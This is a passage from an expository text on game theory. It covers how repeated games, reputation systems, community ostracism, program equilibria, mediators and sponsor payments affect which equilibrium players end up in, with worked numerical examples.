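Players may also not trust each other enough to renegotiate. Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that people distrust the promises of someone who has already cheated. This makes much more cooperation possible in some games, because a cheater cannot talk the others out of a punishment so easily, but in other games it rules out efficient equilibria. The renegotiation procedure also matters. Safronov's *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2025) specifies a procedure that leaves essentially one outcome in a class of two-player games, with each player's payoff proportional to what that player could gain by deviating from cooperation.

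### Moving one at a time

Players who cannot talk may still be able to show what they intend. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. When they choose at the same time in every round, both choosing B forever is an equilibrium at any δ, because a player who alone switches to A gets 0.

*Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) has the players take turns instead, so only one can change their choice in each round. Once both have chosen A, neither leaves it. Let v be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium gives from that point. The player whose turn it is can stay at A, receive 2 now and get at least v afterwards. So v ≥ 2(1 − δ) + δv, which means v ≥ 2.

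Now suppose both players are at B. The player whose turn it is can switch to A and get 0 for one round. The other will then switch too, since that gives 2 in every later round, the highest payoff available. Switching is worth an average of 2δ, or 1.6 at δ = 0.8, compared with 1 for staying at B. Switching is therefore better whenever δ is above 1/2, so the players cannot be stuck at B forever.

Lagunoff and Matsui call their general result an "anti-folk theorem". If all players have identical payoffs and never move at the same time, then every subgame perfect equilibrium among sufficiently patient players gives them almost exactly the best possible payoff. The result holds for any finite number of players and also when they move in random order, so it covers a thermostat game in which the prisoners adjust their dials one at a time. Players in such a game can punish someone for moving towards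 the best outcome, but doing so hurts the punisher just as much.

The theorem does not apply to games with conflicting interests, because players in those games can punish one person while rewarding another. Lagunoff and Matsui cite a folk theorem by Prajit Dutta (1995) that applies to alternating moves under a dimension condition like Fudenberg and Maskin's. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting remains an equilibrium when the players take turns, for the same reason as when they move at the same time.

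Even a slight conflict of interest can matter if the players are patient enough. Lagunoff and Matsui consider games in which one outcome is best for everyone but the players value the other outcomes differently. If the second-best payoff is far enough below the best, only the best outcome remains for an intermediate range of discount factors. When players are very patient, the folk theorem applies again and many outcomes are stable. Very impatient players can get stuck in a worse equilibrium because they won't accept a temporary loss.

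Their later paper, *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?* (2001), gives a more favourable result for a fixed discount factor close to 1. If the players' payoffs are close enough to identical, all equilibria still give them close to the best payoff. The result depends on how small the conflict between the players is relative to their impatience.

### The better equilibrium and the safer one

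In their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to choose among equilibria directly, using two criteria. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone. Risk dominance favours the choice that does better if the other player is equally likely to choose either option. Where the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance.

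To apply both to the running dilemma, suppose each player considers only grim trigger and always defecting. At δ = 0.8, a player's total payoffs are as follows.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Play grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

A player who uses grim trigger instead of always defecting gains 3 if the other player also uses grim trigger. If the other player always defects, the player loses 1 by cooperating once before switching to defection. If p is the chance that the other player uses grim trigger, then grim trigger is at least as good as always defecting when 3p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/4.

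For other discount factors, the gain is (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) and the loss is still 1. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 2/3 the required chance is 1/2, so this is where risk dominance switches from defection to cooperation. At δ = 0.6 the required chance is 2/3, so someone who thinks the other player equally likely to choose either strategy should defect, even though cooperation is an equilibrium and better for both players. Between δ = 1/2 and δ = 2/3, payoff dominance therefore favours cooperation while risk dominance favours defection. Using van Damme's more forgiving penance strategy doesn't change this, because a permanent defector never does penance and so the four payoffs are the same.

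Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, point out that the usual condition for cooperation ignores what a cooperating player gets when the other cheats. Suppose that in the dilemma a lone cooperator gets −1 instead of 0. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium from δ = 1/2, because the payoffs from cooperating and defecting against it haven't changed. But the required chance that the other will cooperate rises to 2(1 − δ), which is 40% at δ = 0.8, and risk dominance now favours cooperation only above δ = 3/4. They find that for a substantial range of payoffs and discount factors, every cooperative equilibrium of the repeated dilemma is risk-dominated.

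The risk also makes it doubtful that players could reach the better equilibrium just by talking. At δ = 0.8, someone who plans to defect forever gets 7 if the other player tries grim trigger and 5 if not. Such a person would therefore also promise to cooperate, so the listener learns little from the promise alone. Refinements that rely on communication work only if players believe each other.

Risk dominance is also limited, because it assumes even odds. A player who has met many cooperators has good reason to expect cooperation, and one in a hostile population has reason to expect the opposite. The formula for p is useful whatever the odds, because it shows how confident a player has to be. Laboratory experiments have tested whether the formula predicts cooperation, and in some models of learning with rare errors, players tend towards the risk-dominant choice in the long run.

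### Choosing what stands out

Players may also share expectations that have nothing to do with payoffs. Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. In his best-known example, from 1960, two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place. Many of those he asked chose Grand Central Station at noon. Meeting anywhere else would have given the same payoffs, but people could guess that others would think of Grand Central.

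Focal points can help players avoid miscoordination. "Both cooperate every time" is much more obvious than "both cooperate, except that player 1 may defect every fourth round", so two strangers who want to cooperate will probably choose the first. But "always defect" is just as simple, so simplicity doesn't favour the good equilibrium. Different plans may also stand out to players with different ideas of fairness, like the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained.

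An existing custom can also be a focal point, and it may then survive attempts to renegotiate it. Farrell and Maskin assume that an old agreement loses its force once the players accept a new one. They describe work by Peter DeMarzo in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original norm. In a class of two-player games, this allows patient players to sustain every feasible outcome above their minmax payoffs. In a related model by Geir Asheim, agreeing to skip a punishment can be dangerous because the other player can pretend to accept, cheat, and then demand a return to the norm. Since neither player carried out the punishment, both count as having violated the norm at the same time, and neither is penalised. A player who foresees this may prefer to go through with a punishment that is bad for both of them.

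## How do punishment and exclusion become self-sustaining?

The punishments in a cooperative equilibrium remain threats until someone makes a mistake. Players sometimes choose the wrong action, misread what a partner did or believe a false report, and then someone has to carry out the threat. Punishment can continue indefinitely if players treat each act of punishment as a new offence, or if the person they punish no longer has a reason to behave well.

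### How one mistake starts a feud

Suppose two players use tit for tat in the running dilemma, and in every round each has a small probability e of doing the opposite of what they intend. Their intentions depend only on the actions in the previous round, so there are four states to track. In the table, C is cooperation, D is defection, and player 1's action comes first.

| Last round | Next round if neither errs | If only player 1 errs | If only player 2 errs | If both err |
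|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | DC | CD | DD |
| CD | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| DC | CD | DD | CC | DC |
| DD | DD | CD | DC | CC |

One error moves the players from mutual cooperation (CC) to a state where only one of them defects (CD or DC). They then take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection, until another error ends the cycle. That error is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

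Each state appears once in every column, so if the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Since errors can take the players from any state to any other, the process settles into this equal distribution in the long run, whatever the starting point. The average payoff is therefore (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, instead of the 2 that the players would get without errors.

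The error rate affects only how soon the players approach this average. If e is 1%, each player has about a 68% chance of cooperating in round 50 and a 57% chance in round 100. Errors therefore reduce payoffs much less in short relationships. At a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the average discounted payoff is still about 1.95.

Grim trigger, which never recovers from an error, does even worse in the long run. With 1% errors, its average payoff is 1.01, barely above that of mutual defection.

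### How much should players forgive?

Generous tit for tat cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability g. Defecting gains 1 immediately but lowers the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round from 1 to g, an expected loss of 2δ(1 − g). Without errors, the gain and loss are equal when g = 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 37.5% at δ = 0.8. With a 1% error rate, this falls to about 36%.

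Generous tit for tat, which forgives a defection with probability g, is subgame perfect only at the exact value of g that leaves players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If players forgive more often, they do better by defecting. If they forgive less often, each does better by cooperating even after a defection, so the threat to retaliate is not credible. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports a similarly exact requirement for cooperative strategies when players take turns and make errors. Such strategies exist only if errors are rare enough. The error rate must be below 25%, for example, when helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2.

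Win-stay lose-shift restores cooperation after a mistake in a different way. A player repeats their last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. If player 1 defects by mistake, player 1 gets 3 and defects again, while player 2 gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

That quick recovery also prevents the strategy from being an equilibrium here. A deliberate defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, a loss discounted to δ. A player therefore gains by defecting whenever δ is below 1. If help were worth 3 to the recipient instead of 2, the loss would be 2 before discounting, and the strategy could deter defection when δ is at least 1/2.

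| Strategy used by both players | Long-run average payoff with 1% errors | Subgame perfect at δ = 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.01 | Yes |
| Tit for tat | 1.50 | No |
| Generous tit for tat (g about 36%) | 1.97 | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.97 | No |

These results depend on the players moving at the same time. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* compares 26 strategies in a game where players take turns and sometimes err. Win-stay lose-shift doesn't correct errors in this game. Two players using it scored 106.5 over a game, about the same as two tit-for-tat players (104.5), while two players using a more forgiving strategy called Forgiver scored 174.8. Yet only always defect and grim trigger were strict equilibria, meaning that a player who switched to any of the other 25 strategies would score less.

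Waiting for a second offence doesn't solve the problem either. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as more forgiving than tit for tat but still resistant to exploitation. That resistance is limited, because a partner who knows the strategy can defect every other round without being punished. In the running dilemma, this partner gets 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on.

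### Punishment that spreads through strangers

In a community of strangers, a victim may never meet the offender again, or may not recognise them. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that such a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them personally. They cooperate until someone defects against them, and then defect against everyone they meet, a pattern economists call contagion.

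Four players are paired at random in each round. If Ann defects against Bob in round one, both defect in round two. They meet each other with probability 1/3. Otherwise each meets one of the other two players, and from then on all four defect. At δ = 0.8, Ann gets a total of about 8.5 by defecting from the start and 10 by cooperating, so the threat of spreading defection deters her. The threat works only if δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 1/2 for fixed partners, because after her first defection Ann may still meet players who are cooperating.

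Bob's retaliation mostly hurts people who did nothing to him. Cooperating in round two would slow the collapse, but it would lower his payoff by 1 immediately and gain him less than half a unit later, so he defects. In some games, however, as Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a patient victim would rather keep cooperating for a while, so the threat of retaliation is not credible.

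In a group of 100, a single defection spreads to about half the members in six rounds and nearly all of them in nine. Deterring the first defection requires a discount factor δ of about 0.9, because a defector can exploit strangers for longer than in a smaller group before most of them are defecting too. Accidental defections spread in the same way as deliberate ones. If each member makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the group averages about one mistake per round, and cooperation soon collapses.

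Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a way to end the punishment. Everyone sees the same random signal before each round, and they all return to cooperation when it takes certain values. In slides that share the paper's title, Min points out that the signal lets players return at the same moment, which matters because players do worse by cooperating while others are still defecting. Min adds that the signal also makes the punishment short enough that players are willing to start it.

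With four players and δ = 0.8, the signal can have a chance of about 14% of ending the punishment in each round. The punishment then lasts about six rounds on average and is still just enough to deter Ann. At δ = 0.95, fewer than three rounds are enough. Ellison also showed that cooperation can survive small errors without a public signal, but the players then need a more elaborate arrangement in which punishments recur at set intervals forever.

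Even with the signal, errors have to be rare relative to the size of the group. Wolitzky notes that Ellison's result holds when errors become rare in a group of fixed size, but not when the group grows and the expected number of errors per round stays the same.

Players who always defect are a more serious problem. Wolitzky reports a theorem that if each player has a fixed chance of always defecting, however small, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population are always close to those from mutual defection. One more defector among thousands hardly changes how the others behave, so a rational player loses almost nothing later by defecting too. Recognising partners doesn't help much if the same two people rarely meet. Gossip can help, because it lets people learn about a partner from others and punish that person rather than everyone.

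### When outcasts have nothing to lose

Suppose the community knows who has defected. Members in good standing cooperate with one another and defect against outcasts, and the label of outcast is permanent. Outcasts are so few that members nearly always meet other members.

Nothing an outcast does now changes how others treat them later, so outcasts always defect, and members do best to defect against them. Every encounter confirms the label, even if the original accusation was false. In effect, members play the mutual-defection equilibrium with outcasts and the cooperative one with each other.

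The same person would behave differently if there were a way back. At δ = 0.8, a lifetime as an outcast is worth 5. If one act of cooperation restored good standing, the outcast would get 0 now and a future worth 10 from the next round, which is worth 8 today. If cooperation didn't always work, the outcast would keep trying as long as each attempt had more than a 25% chance of success. Below that, even someone who wanted to rejoin would do better to defect, and observers might take this as proof that the person was beyond reform.

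Exclusion could still break down if some members profited from dealing with outcasts. A further rule prevents this by making anyone who deals with an outcast an outcast too. In the example, a member who breaks this rule loses 1 in every later round, a discounted total of 4 at δ = 0.8. Members would therefore refuse to deal with an outcast even if the deal offered up to 4 more (twice their normal payoff per round) than they could get elsewhere.

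Akerlof (1976) used this idea in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* to explain how caste rules can persist. In ordinary economic models, two people who trade don't have to worry about how third parties will react. In a caste society, someone who breaks a taboo loses the cooperation of people who had no part in the transaction. Those people shun the offender because they would otherwise be shunned themselves.

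Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, applies the same reasoning to an unpopular ruler. Suppose a person who disobeys gains n, loses k from the ruler's own punishment and loses d from being ostracised by everyone else. People obey if n − k − d < 0, which can hold even if k is zero. In Basu's formal model, each person owns one good, needs all the others and has to give the king one unit. Anyone who refuses is disloyal, and so is anyone who trades with a disloyal person. Anyone who refuses therefore loses all trade without the king having to do anything. The same thing could happen without a king, with each person throwing away one unit as a ritual.

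The model also shows that obedience is poor evidence of support. Basu adds a second province whose people don't need the first province's goods and who refuse to pay. The refusers look braver than the payers, but the payers may care less about the king's displeasure and pay because they have more trade to lose.

All members could agree to stop obeying together, which is the kind of joint deviation that strong equilibrium covers. But Basu points out that disloyalty could include trying to organise such an agreement, so the first person to suggest it would risk being ostracised.

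Exclusion between groups can leave the whole community better off. Choy (2013), in *Constructing Social Division to Support Cooperation*, models identical groups whose members search for partners only within their own group. People who have dealt with an outside group are expected to search there again, so they could replace a partner more easily and have less to lose by cheating. Others therefore trust them less, which keeps the groups apart. This separation also makes cooperation within each group easier to sustain, and the community can benefit overall if that cooperation is valuable enough.

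### Why victims may not report offenders

The discussion so far has assumed that the community knows who defected. In practice, someone usually has to report the defection. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that permanent exclusion can give victims a reason to keep quiet.

In the model, three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, meet in pairs at random times. When two of them meet, each chooses an effort a, which costs a² and gives the other a + a². If both make the same effort, each gains a. Someone who shirks while the other works gains a + a², so higher effort benefits both but also makes shirking more tempting. People can hide what has happened to them but cannot invent events.

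If each pair relies only on its own threat to stop cooperating, the highest effort it can sustain is λ/r, where λ is how often a pair meets and r is how quickly the players discount the future. When λ = r, this effort is 1, but if everyone automatically learned of every offence, the threat of losing both partners would sustain an effort of 2.

Now suppose the three try to sustain an effort of 1.25 and Ann shirks on Bob. If Bob tells Carol, they both exclude Ann forever. Bob and Carol can then sustain an effort of only 1 between themselves, and their relationship is worth 2 to Bob from that point on. If Bob says nothing, Carol still makes an effort of 1.25, and Bob can gain 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8, by shirking on her. That is more than 2, so he hides Ann's offence and cheats Carol.

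The same problem arises at any effort above 1. Ali and Miller prove in a more general model that permanent ostracism can never give players a higher expected payoff than separate threats within each pair. Excluding Ann removes someone who could have punished Bob, and Bob knows this before Carol does.

Forgiveness restores some of Bob's incentive to be honest. If Ann will eventually return, Bob wants to be in good standing when she does. With at least four players who are patient enough or meet often enough, Ali and Miller find an equilibrium with temporary ostracism that is strictly better than the permanent kind. Offenders return at separate random times. If everyone returned at once, as with Ellison's public signal, this particular arrangement would do no better than separate threats. (In an experiment by Solda and Villeval, in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, a quicker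 return also reduced retaliation when group members voted on how long to exclude someone.)

The argument against permanent ostracism depends on Carol not knowing when Ann and Bob met. If meetings are public and the people involved can prove what happened, silence is itself suspicious, and permanent ostracism can work.

Victims may also stay silent because they fear retaliation. Wolitzky describes evidence from eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other. In 2006 and 2007, sellers often rated buyers soon after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings.

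### Do bad labels spread or heal?

Even with honest reports, a community has to decide how to judge people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. Researchers study this with a game in which a donor can give up something small to help a recipient, and observers then label the donor good or bad. Under nearly all the rules they study, helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. The rules differ in how observers should label the donor when the recipient is bad, which *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* identifies as the crucial part of a rule.

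*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* defines four common rules. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) propose a fifth, Staying, in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. Under Staying, the donor's label doesn't change if the recipient is bad.

To compare them, suppose everyone agrees on the labels, starts out good and acts as a donor once per round. Donors try to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, but do the opposite by mistake 1% of the time.

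| Rule | Donor helps a bad person | Donor refuses a bad person | Share of people labelled bad in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | 50% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 100% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 1% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 1% |
| Staying | No change | No change | 1% |

Under scoring, a donor who refuses to help a bad person becomes bad too, and the next person asked to help that donor faces the same problem. A bad label therefore passes from person to person until an error stops it. This is tit for tat on the scale of a community, and in the long run half of all actions are likewise refusals.

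Shunning is worse because a donor who meets a bad person becomes bad whether or not they help. Bad people can recover only by helping someone good, and as bad labels spread there are fewer good people to help. About half the population is bad after 70 rounds, and eventually everyone is.

Under simple standing and stern judging, refusing to help a bad person is acceptable, so the bad label doesn't spread to those who refuse. A bad person can also recover good standing at the next opportunity by helping someone good. Stern judging condemns those who help outcasts, as the caste rule does, but unlike the caste rule it lets outcasts recover their standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged in a model of competition between groups, and attributed its success partly to its strict punishment and quick forgiveness.

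The rules also affect whether donors want to punish. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* points out that under scoring, refusing to help someone with a bad reputation damages the donor's own. A donor who cares about the future may therefore help instead, and if everyone did that, a bad reputation would have no consequences. Simple standing and stern judging avoid this conflict, but they require observers to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. According to Wolitzky, observers can manage with less information if people can punish by declining to interact rather than by defecting, because a record of each person's own actions is then enough to distinguish punishment from exploitation.

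The calculation in the table assumes that everyone agrees on who is bad. Suppose instead that Carol thinks Bob is bad and Dan thinks he is good, and both watch Ann decide whether to help him. Under stern judging, Carol approves only if Ann refuses and Dan approves only if she helps, so they will disagree about Ann whatever she does. Under simple standing, Ann can keep the good opinion of both by helping Bob.

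## Can contracts, mediators or better rules leave only the good equilibrium?

Carol and Dan disagree about Ann because each has to judge for themselves whether she did the right thing. Players can avoid such disputes by leaving the decision to a device with a fixed rule, such as a computer program, a mediator or a contract. A device can also respond to a defection in the same round, so cooperation no longer depends on patience. Most devices still leave mutual defection as an equilibrium. Some contracts and payments remove it, but they either need a sponsor's money or give one player most of the gain.

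### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two players in the dilemma each submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses its owner's action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players meet only once.

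A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for it. If players can produce a set of payoffs by randomising independently, and each player gets at least their minmax payoff, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. In the proof, the programs use the same text comparison, playing the target actions if the texts match and the minmax punishment if they don't.

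The theorem covers the lopsided arrangement from the repeated game. When the texts match, the program could make player 1 defect with probability 40% and player 2 always cooperate, which gives them payoffs of 2.4 and 1.2. The theorem also covers a program that cooperates with its own copy only 10% of the time, which gives each player 1.1.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If player 2 submits a program that always defects, player 1 gets at most 1 with any program, so player 1 loses nothing by submitting the same one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium.

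Comparing texts also makes miscoordination easy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one extra comment in the code, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make the other program defect. Two players who both want to cooperate could end up with 1 each because one formatted the file differently.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead. One of them defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. When two copies meet, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, so it's not obvious what they will do. They cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this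 theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true.

The same logic can also produce defection. A program could instead cooperate unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although this rule sounds friendlier, Critch and colleagues show that two copies of the program defect against each other, because a proof that both defect would make both defect.

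Simulation is a simpler alternative. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates with probability 1% and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Two such programs simulate each other until one reaches the 1% case, after about 100 steps on average, and then both cooperate. Someone who always defects against this program gets an average payoff of only 1.02. But with three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes this problem and adds that, even with two players, these programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. None of these programs removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, because players can still submit programs that always defect.

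### Letting someone else decide

A mediator does not require code. The table shows the running dilemma with the mediator described earlier, who cooperates only if both players delegate. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 delegates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates alone | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

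Both players delegating is an equilibrium, and so is both defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to delegate.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of such mediators in a 2009 paper. According to the summary in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), they showed that in every symmetric game, some mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff in an equilibrium where everyone delegates. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in strong equilibria, which also withstand joint deviations. The single-round dilemma has no strong equilibrium without a mediator, but with one, it is a strong equilibrium for both players to delegate. Mutual defection is not strong because the two players could both do better by agreeing to delegate. So a mediator can leave only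 the good equilibrium if the players can act together, but not if each has to decide alone.

With more players, the mediator also has to do less than it could for those who delegate when others don't. Suppose three players can each contribute 1 to a fund that pays every player 0.6 per contribution. If all three contribute, each gains 0.8. If only two delegate, a mediator doing its best for them would contribute on their behalf, since each would gain 0.2 instead of nothing. But then the third player gets 1.2 by staying out and only 0.8 by joining. If the mediator contributes only when all three delegate, staying out yields nothing, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

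The stricter rule also makes refusal more stable. If only one player has delegated, a second gains 0.2 by joining under the lenient rule but nothing under the strict one. Ivanov and colleagues ran into the free-riding problem when they trained a mediator only to maximise total payoffs. Some agents refused to delegate in order to exploit those who did, so the training had to include constraints that made delegating worthwhile.

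In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues treat programs, lawyers and price-matching advertisements as commitment devices in one model. Each player may choose a device, which picks an action after seeing the other player's device. The device may not respond to the other player's final action, because such commitments can contradict each other. For example, two shops cannot each charge $50 less than the other.

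Their folk theorem for two players goes further than Tennenholtz's because their devices can also randomise together. Suppose two firms can each enter a market that has room for one. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns 0. If each enters independently with the same probability, each can expect to earn at most about 2.8. If they toss a coin to decide which one enters, each expects 5.

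Neither firm has to trust the other to toss a fair coin. Each submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If this part is below one half, the first firm enters. Otherwise, the second does. As long as one firm's number is truly random, the other firm cannot influence which of them enters.

But the devices must specify the same plan; otherwise, both players fall back on their minmax strategies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that doing better under their construction takes a lot of coordination. In the running dilemma, if one player chooses equal cooperation and the other chooses the plan with payoffs of 2.4 and 1.2, both get 1.

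### Why refusing remains an equilibrium

Mutual defection survives because these devices are voluntary. If player 2 refuses the device and defects, no device can give player 1 more than 1, the payoff from the best reply to defection. Player 1 can get that by refusing and defecting too. The argument works for any equilibrium of the original game and any device that players can ignore.

Mutual defection is only weakly stable in the mediated dilemma. Defecting is weakly dominated, because delegating is never worse and is better if the other player also delegates. A player who sees any chance that the other will delegate should therefore delegate too. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example with lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and hiring one is never worse than any alternative if the fee is negligible.

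If the fee is 0.1, refusing is strictly better against someone who refuses, so the bad equilibrium remains. Hiring the lawyer is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 10% chance that the other player will do the same. That is still less than the 25% that grim trigger requires at a discount factor of δ = 0.8.

Weak dominance doesn't eliminate any programs when players can submit whatever program they like. For every program P, there is another that cooperates with P and defects against everything else. Against that program, P gets at least 2 and any other program gets at most 1, so P is not weakly dominated. This holds even for the program that always defects. Selection is therefore easier with a short menu of devices than with an unlimited one.

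### When every equilibrium has to be good

Two ratios distinguish having a good equilibrium from having only good ones. The price of stability is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the best equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the second ratio in 1999 to study congestion in networks.

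The best total payoff in the single-round dilemma is 4, and its only equilibrium has a total of 2, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 2. Adding the mediator reduces the price of stability to 1 but leaves the price of anarchy at 2. Repetition has the same effect when δ is at least 1/2.

Neither ratio measures how likely each equilibrium is, and both are meaningless if a total can be zero or negative. In the earlier dilemma with an extra punishment option, for instance, very patient players could average almost −2 each. The gap between the best total and the worst equilibrium total is then nearly 8 per round, compared with 2 without the option.

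A designer can bring the price of anarchy down to 1 only by making every equilibrium good, which theorists call full implementation. Eric Maskin worked out in the 1970s when this is possible and published the result in 1999. In his setting, the players know which outcome is best but the designer does not.

Suppose three villagers all know whether a bridge or a road would serve them better, and all want the better one. An official who doesn't know asks each of them and follows the majority. If all three ask for the road when the bridge is better, no villager can change the result alone, so this is a bad equilibrium.

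Now suppose the official follows a unanimous request but otherwise builds whatever the odd one out asked for, and that the bridge is better. If all three villagers ask for the road, any of them can get the bridge by asking for it instead. If two ask for the bridge and one for the road, the official builds the road, but the one who asked for it can get the bridge by switching. If all three or only one of them ask for the bridge, the official builds it. The same reasoning applies when the road is better, so every equilibrium gives the villagers the better option, even though the rule looks perverse.

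The rule works because objecting is worthwhile only if the others are asking for the wrong thing. Maskin's general condition, monotonicity, guarantees that someone will then have a reason to object. Suppose an outcome is right in one situation and, in a second situation, it has not fallen below any alternative in anyone's ranking. Monotonicity requires the outcome to be right in the second situation too. Otherwise the players could go on behaving as they did in the first situation, nobody would gain by objecting, and the wrong outcome would still be an equilibrium.

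Maskin showed that monotonicity is also enough if there are at least three players and the designer always accepts an outcome that everyone, or everyone but one, ranks first. In his general construction, when several players disagree, whoever names the largest number chooses the outcome. A loser can always name a larger number, so players have no best choice, which removes the bad equilibria. Matthew Jackson criticised constructions of this kind in 1992.

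Kalai and colleagues note that in implementation theory, the designer has the authority to replace the original game. If the villagers dislike the official's rule, they cannot build the road themselves instead. When a device is voluntary, players who refuse it return to the original game and all its equilibria, unless something changes what they get by refusing.

### Paying for certainty

A sponsor with no authority over the players can remove a bad equilibrium by changing their payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, study a sponsor who cannot ban actions or impose fines but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. They calculate the least the sponsor must pay to make every player's strategy in a given outcome dominant. This amount is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from that outcome.

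In the single-round dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the price is 2. The sponsor promises each player 1 if both cooperate and slightly more than 1 to a player who cooperates alone. Cooperation raises the players' total by 2, so the sponsor pays as much as the players gain from cooperating.

If the good outcome is already an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating from it, so the sponsor can bring it about without paying anything. Suppose two players each choose between grim trigger and always defecting, with δ = 0.8. Against a permanent defector, grim trigger earns 4 and always defecting earns 5. If the sponsor promises 1.1 in compensation to any player who follows grim trigger and meets a permanent defector, grim trigger becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players then follow it, so the sponsor never pays.

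This guarantee works only if the players trust the sponsor, and if the sponsor can observe their actions and distinguish a permanent defector from someone who made a mistake. The calculation also assumes that players consider only two strategies. In the full repeated game, they could still settle on other plans that the guarantee doesn't cover.

If the sponsor cannot make payments depend on the other player's behaviour, it must pay something to be certain of cooperation. The sponsor could offer a flat bonus to anyone who follows grim trigger. A bonus of just over 1 makes player 1 cooperate whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can work this out and would get 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting, so player 2 needs no bonus.

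| Sponsor's aim at δ = 0.8 | Player 1's bonus | Player 2's bonus | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation is the only equilibrium, with equal bonuses | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | Just over 2 |
| Cooperation is the only equilibrium, at the lowest cost | Just over 1 | 0 | Just over 1 |

Economists call the cheapest scheme "divide and conquer", and Ilya Segal analysed it for a broad class of contracts in 2003. Here it costs little compared with the gain from cooperation, which raises the players' combined payoff from 10 to 20. The scheme works only if player 2 knows about player 1's bonus and trusts player 1 to respond to it.

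The method can also lock players into an outcome that is bad for them. A dominant supplier can pay a few buyers to sign exclusive contracts, leaving a cheaper rival with too few customers to enter the market. The other buyers then lose nothing by signing too, and may do so without payment.

The cost can rise steeply with group size. Suppose a project is certain to succeed if everyone works, and each person who shirks halves its chances. Working costs each person 1, and the employer can see only whether the project succeeds.

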